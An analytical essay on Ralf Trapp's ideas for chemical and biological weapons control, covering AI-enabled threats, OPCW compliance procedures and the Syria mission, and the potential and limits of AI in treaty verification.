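Some specialists think the discussion of AI has become a distraction. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that imagined AI-enabled attacks dominate the headlines while Russia uses the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine and the Chinese military rethinks biological warfare. They connect this with a loss of expertise in the US government. For example, the Pentagon ended an advisory committee on threat reduction in 2019, and a conference series that brought together technical and policy staff stopped after 2023. They think people from other fields have filled the gap with speculation, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) supports the historical part of this complaint. It finds that terrorists in those years experimented only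 with crude weapons that killed few people, although its subtitle also refers to the "possibility of a dystopian future".

Trapp would probably agree with much of the criticism, since he and Martellini made a similar point about old technology, using the example of chlorine in Syria. But the same objection applies to their claim that AI could make materials "less essential", because they give no case in which this has happened.

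There is also evidence for this concern. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that AI developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States now treat a major AI-enabled biological or chemical attack as a credible possibility. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, writes that the AI company Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These requests show that some people are interested in such work, but not that they could have carried it out.

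Arnold and Mauroni make a good case about priorities, but they do not show that AI-enabled weapons are implausible. Governments need much the same experts for both problems. Someone who understands how armies use chloropicrin is also well placed to judge whether an AI-designed molecule would be useful to them.

### A "post-proliferation" world

Trapp's preferred response to the spread of technology predates his writing on AI. In 2011 he and the arms control researcher Caitríona McLeish published "The life science revolution and the BWC", which Martellini and Trapp quote at length. McLeish and Trapp start from the fact that governments no longer control how people use discoveries in the life sciences. Companies, universities and private laboratories do much of the work, and the tools are available across the world. In this sense, proliferation, the spread of the means to make a weapon, has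 already happened. They write that in such a "post-proliferation" world, the traditional ways of controlling proliferation "are certain to fail".

They conclude that governments should share the task with scientists, industry and the public. The aim is still to support the ban on biological weapons, but with more people feeling responsible for it.

"Certain to fail" is too strong as a general rule. McLeish and Trapp were writing about biology, where materials are easy to find. Controls on materials still matter for chemical weapons, and even more for nuclear ones. Lentzos's point about skill also complicates the argument, because the tools of biology can spread widely without spreading the ability to make a weapon.

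In 2020, Martellini and Trapp extended the approach to other fields. They wanted schools and universities to teach ethics as a normal part of science rather than as a separate lesson about security. They also suggested that laboratories, manufacturers and traders adopt voluntary systems for checking their own compliance, similar to the quality assurance schemes in which companies already seek certification. One of their reasons was that laws always lag behind science. At one point they called the ethical responsibility of scientists and engineers "the only practical solution", but they also wrote that it does not replace laws and penalties.

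The toxic-molecule study shows why professional judgement matters, because the researchers had to decide how much of their work to publish. The OPCW's working group has similarly asked the organisation to build contacts with AI developers, scientific journals and companies that sell software for planning chemical synthesis. But voluntary rules work best with people who already take the risk seriously. Blum says that many in industry and finance believe the benefits of AI in chemistry outweigh any danger, and that young companies may lack the money and staff to protect themselves.

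### Resilience

Shared responsibility will not stop every attack, so Martellini and Trapp want governments to put more emphasis on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from an incident. They argue that nobody can forecast these incidents in enough detail to prepare for each one. A US assessment of biological terrorism covered 37 hazards and 20 targets, among other variables, and produced more than 5 billion theoretical scenarios, over 600,000 of which had consequences. A 2012 audit found that only two of the 12 relevant federal response plans drew directly on such assessments.

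They therefore favour general preparations, such as strong public health services and emergency responders who can call on specialists when necessary. These are useful whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. The same reasoning suits AI, though they do not apply it there, because a general capacity to respond does not depend on guessing which molecule a program might propose. However, general measures alone cannot prepare doctors for every new agent, because some poisons act within minutes and need a particular treatment.

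### Would this weaken the ban?

If governments announce that proliferation is unavoidable, a state that wants chemical weapons may conclude that others will tolerate them. Martellini and Trapp give this objection some support by writing that traditional arms control is becoming outdated and that society must "learn how to live with these risks". They also compare the problem to deepfakes, fabricated videos that two American scholars had argued democracies would have to get used to. The comparison is unfortunate because chemical and biological weapons, unlike lying, are banned by treaty.

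They argue that the ban itself must stay as it is and that the basic structure of the treaties is still valid. They also say that prevention and protection "must not be neglected". In their view, governments should revise definitions and procedures as science advances without weakening the norms, which should be "perpetual".

The two positions are compatible if one distinguishes the ability to make a weapon from the decision to make one. The ban on chemical weapons does not depend on keeping chemical knowledge scarce, because of the general purpose criterion. A government can accept that many people know how to make a poison and still punish anyone who makes it as a weapon.

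A harder problem is that governments could use resilience as a reason to give less money and attention to inspections and enforcement. Martellini and Trapp do not say how to divide resources between resilience and these measures. Better hospitals and codes of conduct would not stop the norm against chemical weapons from eroding, which Blum warns can happen when governments fail to respond to lesser violations, such as the use of tear gas in war.

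## What would he change in verification and compliance, and where could AI help?

Trapp would keep both treaties and change how governments apply them. He and Martellini took this position in their 2020 introduction, where they included the methods of checking compliance among the things to update. Trapp addressed compliance in two studies for UNIDIR, in 2019 and 2021, drawing much of his evidence from the war in Syria. He hardly discussed AI in those studies. The detailed proposals for using AI in verification come from the OPCW's 2026 working group.

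### Updating the definitions and the inspections

Martellini and Trapp think the BWC's definition of a biological weapon should cover "artificial DNA", meaning synthetic DNA whose base pairs (the paired units that carry genetic information) do not occur in nature. The BWC's members have already agreed that the ban covers synthetic agents, so this would be a modest extension. They could adopt it as a shared understanding without amending the treaty. The change would prevent a state from arguing that an organism with an unnatural genetic code falls outside the ban.

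The CWC example concerns the inspection of plants that make unlisted chemicals. Martellini and Trapp want the rules to take account of biological production, 3D printing and cloud manufacturing. The present rules start from a plant and what its operator makes there, but in cloud manufacturing the customer who chooses the product may not own a plant. Inspectors might therefore learn more from customers' orders than from the equipment. Martellini and Trapp do not say what the new rules should contain. They also want scientists to work as partners of the diplomats who review the treaties, but admit that how to arrange this "is not clear today".

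### How a compliance concern moves through the CWC

Better inspections would produce better facts, but someone would still have to judge whether a state has broken the treaty. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the Technical Secretariat establishes the facts, while the Executive Council has the central role in making that judgement, which he describes as a political process.

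Most problems never reach this point. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the members' first declarations were still missing, often because governments had underestimated the work. The OPCW sent reminders, helped draft laws and trained officials, and avoided calling anyone non-compliant. It took a similar approach when Russia and the United States were about to miss the final 2012 deadline for destroying their stockpiles. The members agreed that destruction would continue under additional reporting and review. Trapp thinks this worked better than amending the treaty, which would have made the delay seem normal.

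If a state suspects a more serious violation, its concern can pass through these stages:

1. The state asks the other government for clarification, which is due within 10 days.
2. It asks the Executive Council to obtain an explanation. The Director-General may appoint experts to examine the available information.
3. It demands a challenge inspection, which the Council can stop only by a three-quarters majority. The inspected state may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.
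4. The Council considers the findings and can tell the state to correct the problem by a set date.
5. If the state does not comply, the conference of all members can suspend some of its rights. It can recommend collective measures for serious violations and refer the gravest cases to the United Nations.

The Council can take these decisions by a two-thirds majority, and no member has a veto. But for its first 15 years, it worked almost entirely by consensus and put off decisions when members disagreed. As of 2021, no state had ever used the second or third stage. Trapp and Tang suggest that the political threshold was too high, because both procedures begin with an explicit accusation.

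Even the first stage can turn into a dispute. In October 2021, 45 states sent Russia formal questions about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied with its account and its own questions for the Secretariat and four European governments.

### Syria as a test of the system

In 2012 Trapp was writing about what the OPCW should do once the declared stockpiles were gone. A year later the OPCW was removing chemical weapons from Syria during its civil war. Syria had joined the CWC in September 2013, after a sarin attack on the Ghouta district near Damascus and under the threat of Western military strikes.

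In *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*, Trapp (2015) drew on questionnaires and on interviews with 33 current and former staff to examine how the organisation coped. He found that sixteen years of routine inspections had produced a culture "unsuitable for work in non-routine environments" and that nobody had tested the contingency plans in practice. Routine work had also declined in the transition to a world without stockpiles, which reduced the organisation's depth of expertise and weakened some of the skills it suddenly needed.

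The staff improvised several verification methods. Where a site was too dangerous to visit, they inspected it through tamper-proof video cameras that recorded their location by GPS. They used satellite images to plan visits and check some of the information they received, and they monitored open sources before Syria submitted its declaration. They also put off most of the chemical analysis until the materials had left the country. Trapp was still confident that nobody had diverted any of the declared material, because the records from loading, shipping and destruction supported one another. He wanted the OPCW to keep several of these methods for later use.

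The OPCW commissioned the report and commented on it before he finished it, so it is not a fully independent audit. His confidence also applies only to what Syria had declared. The more serious doubt was whether Syria had declared everything, and new reports of chemical attacks appeared in 2014.

No government asked for a challenge inspection. Instead, the Director-General negotiated with the Syrian authorities to set up two special teams. The Fact-Finding Mission investigated alleged uses of chemical weapons, and the Declaration Assessment Team looked for gaps in Syria's declaration. Trapp thinks that governments feared the political risks of a challenge inspection and that a failed one could have damaged the procedure itself.

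The special teams gained access, but the members had not negotiated terms of reference for them, so Syria and Russia could dispute their methods as well as their conclusions. After the mission reported on an alleged chlorine attack in Douma in 2018, the two countries objected, among other things, that some findings were probabilistic or relied on assumptions. Trapp's 2019 paper quotes a book chapter he co-wrote, which warns that there may be a limit to how far the OPCW can rely on such arrangements.

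The Fact-Finding Mission had no mandate to name the attackers. A joint team of the United Nations and the OPCW had that mandate, and it held Syrian forces responsible for some attacks and Islamic State for others. Russia vetoed an extension of the team's work in November 2017. In June 2018, the CWC's members voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW itself the task of naming those responsible in Syria.

In 2019 Trapp was unsure how this would work, and he noted that the members had never used the treaty's sanctions. They first did so in April 2021, when they suspended Syria's voting rights and its right to hold office in the organisation. The OPCW's new investigation team had found that the Syrian air force used chemical weapons in March 2017. The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare what it had left out, but Syria did not.

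Trapp and Tang welcome this as a shift from a "managerial" to a "coercive" approach. It showed that a majority could act without the Security Council's agreement. But the penalty came four years after the attacks, and losing its vote in The Hague did not affect the government's ability to fight. The Security Council could have imposed binding sanctions, but its permanent members disagreed about who was responsible.

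### The six proposals of 2021

Trapp and Tang make six recommendations, most of which respond to problems that the Syrian case exposed. They discuss many of the political obstacles but do not match each one to a proposal as this table does.

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Main political obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the OPCW's forensic, analytical and investigative work | Investigators need evidence that can withstand hostile scrutiny | Members must pay for it, and an accused state's allies may reject the findings anyway |
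| Review members' compliance more systematically | The OPCW issues no regular conclusion about each state | Governments may treat questions as accusations |
| Study a general mechanism for identifying attackers | The investigation team's own mandate covers only Syria | Some members think this work exceeds the OPCW's powers |
| Review national criminal laws and train police, prosecutors and judges | Treaty sanctions against states do not punish individuals | Governments are reluctant to share intelligence and cooperate across legal systems |
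| Review the inspection of the chemical industry | New technology allows smaller weapons programmes, and illegal networks can supply them | Some governments resist wider inspections |
| Hold regular consultations among international bodies | Many organisations deal with parts of the same threat | They have separate mandates, and their members disagree |

For the second proposal, Trapp and Tang compare the OPCW with the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency uses declarations, inspections and open sources to reach an annual conclusion about each state's compliance with its nuclear obligations. The OPCW evaluates declarations but gives no such overall judgement. Trapp and Tang suggest voluntary peer reviews as one way to build confidence. These would be easier for states to accept than a formal verdict, but a state with something to hide could decline to take part.

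The third proposal is the most contentious. In the 2018 debate, Cuba argued that the OPCW should remain purely technical, and India objected to giving the Secretariat new powers. Trapp and Tang ask only for a study, which is probably the most that members could have accepted. The study would also have to address the distinction Trapp stressed in 2019 between a state's compliance with a treaty and an individual's guilt. The same laboratory result may matter to both, but a criminal court has its own rules on evidence and due process.

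The fourth proposal partly responds to Russia's 2016 call for a new convention against chemical terrorism. Trapp and Tang thought the draft conflicted with the CWC, but that Russia had identified real weaknesses in legal cooperation. They preferred to strengthen the existing treaty, if necessary with a special protocol.

Their fifth proposal returns to a concern Trapp raised in 2008 about plants that make unlisted chemicals. They want inspectors to concentrate on plants whose materials and technologies matter most to the CWC, and the OPCW to review the schedules. The CWC's negotiators had given little attention to assassinations with tiny amounts of poison. After the attack with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, the members added several groups of chemicals to Schedule 1, the first changes to the schedules since the treaty entered into force more than twenty years earlier.

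### What AI could do for inspectors

Trapp's recommendations on satellite images, remote monitoring and open sources would produce more data that an AI system for inspectors could analyse, though Martellini and Trapp did not describe such a system. The proposals that follow come from the OPCW working group, which looked at AI as a help to verification as well as a danger.

The group's most concrete proposal is for the Secretariat to convert old and new declarations into machine-readable text, translate them, and extract the relevant information into a secure database. Experts would review every entry, and the system would keep the original and a record of all changes. An inspector preparing for a visit could then compare a plant's current declaration with those of earlier years without searching through files in several languages. AI could also look for inconsistencies, such as a reported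 export with no matching import in the other country's declaration.

AI also looks promising for chemical analysis. Laboratories identify a substance partly by its spectrum, a pattern recorded by an instrument. Chemists compare the spectrum with reference data, which may not exist for a new compound. The group recommends exploring AI models that predict spectra, along with properties such as toxicity and stability, for chemicals related to known warfare agents. It also wants the OPCW to test whether AI can combine readings from several sensors, including those on drones.

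This could support the stronger forensic work that Trapp and Tang recommend. But identifying a chemical does not show who used it, so investigators also need witnesses, munition fragments and a secure record of who handled each sample. Impurities may help link a sample to a particular source, but AI can make that comparison only if the laboratory has suitable reference samples.

The group is more cautious about satellite images, which it presents mainly as a way to prepare missions and protect inspectors, much as the OPCW used them in Syria. An image may show new construction or damage, but seldom which chemical a building contains.

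The group also recommends AI-supported simulations, which could let inspectors practise for incidents too dangerous to stage, and a secure chatbot that could give them technical information during their work. It wants the Secretariat to hire data scientists and software engineers, because an organisation without such staff would have to rely on vendors' claims about their products.

### Where AI results could mislead

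Serious violations are rare, so even an accurate program could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the OPCW has declarations for 5,000 plants, and ten of them conceal a serious problem. A program that detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other plants would produce about 260 alerts, of which only nine would be real. Experts could dismiss many of the false alarms quickly, but each question to a government takes time and may cause offence. A stricter setting would reduce the false alarms but would probably miss more real cases.

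A program can find contradictions within a declaration, but it needs information from elsewhere to find a plant that the declaration omits. Consultations with the Syrian authorities led them to declare an additional production facility and three research facilities. That took interviews, site visits and sampling as well as document analysis. A program that learns from past declarations may also learn to treat a common omission as normal.

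Much of the useful information is confidential. Companies disclose commercial secrets in their declarations, and governments disclose details of their defences, so the OPCW cannot simply send the files to a commercial AI service. The working group wants its proposed chatbot to run on a system with no connection to outside networks. This protects the data but makes the software harder to update and limits what outside scientists can check.

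Trapp's 2019 paper offers a good test for results that nobody can explain. He writes that a technical finding must bear directly on the legal question, come from accepted methods with known margins of error, and be judged by accepted criteria. An AI score that marks a plant as "unusual" fails the first requirement, since an unusual plant may be legal. If the developers cannot say how often the program makes mistakes, the score also fails the second. Syria and Russia disputed the Douma findings even though inspectors could describe their methods. A conclusion that depended on an unexplained score would have been easier for them to dispute.

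To address some of these problems, the working group wants experts to remain responsible for decisions and wants independent checks of developers' claims about their models. With these safeguards, AI could help inspectors decide where to look, and inspectors could then support any accusation with evidence that other governments can examine.

### Why the BWC is harder to verify

These tools would have much less data to use under the BWC, which has no mandatory declarations or routine inspections. Its members have agreed to exchange annual reports on relevant laboratories and outbreaks, but many do not submit them and no international body verifies their contents.

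Biology is also harder to inspect than other fields. Trapp explains that inspectors can count missiles fairly easily and keep strict accounts of nuclear material, but industrial chemistry usually requires risk assessments and spot checks. In biology, a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a small sample, so inspectors who measure its stock learn little about what it could produce later. Many dangerous organisms also occur in nature, and a vaccine plant may have much the same equipment as a weapons plant. AI might find an unusual pattern in purchases or publications, but inspectors would have no routine right to visit the laboratory to find out why.

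Governments have made more progress on investigating the use of biological weapons. Trapp and Tang describe training for the United Nations Secretary-General's investigators and a growing network of laboratories that can identify biological agents. The OPCW has organised tests in which laboratories analyse ricin, and it plans a toxin laboratory network that would serve both treaties.

Trapp's practical contribution to the BWC has been through exercises on Article VII, under which members promise to help a state that asks for assistance if the Security Council decides that a treaty violation has put it in danger. The article does not specify what evidence the state must provide or who should coordinate the help. The formal duty also depends on the Council, where any permanent member can block a decision, as Russia did over Syria. Exercises can show officials which requests and offers of help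 to prepare before an outbreak, though they cannot remove the veto. Once an outbreak begins, doctors may have to treat patients long before anyone knows whether the disease was spread deliberately.
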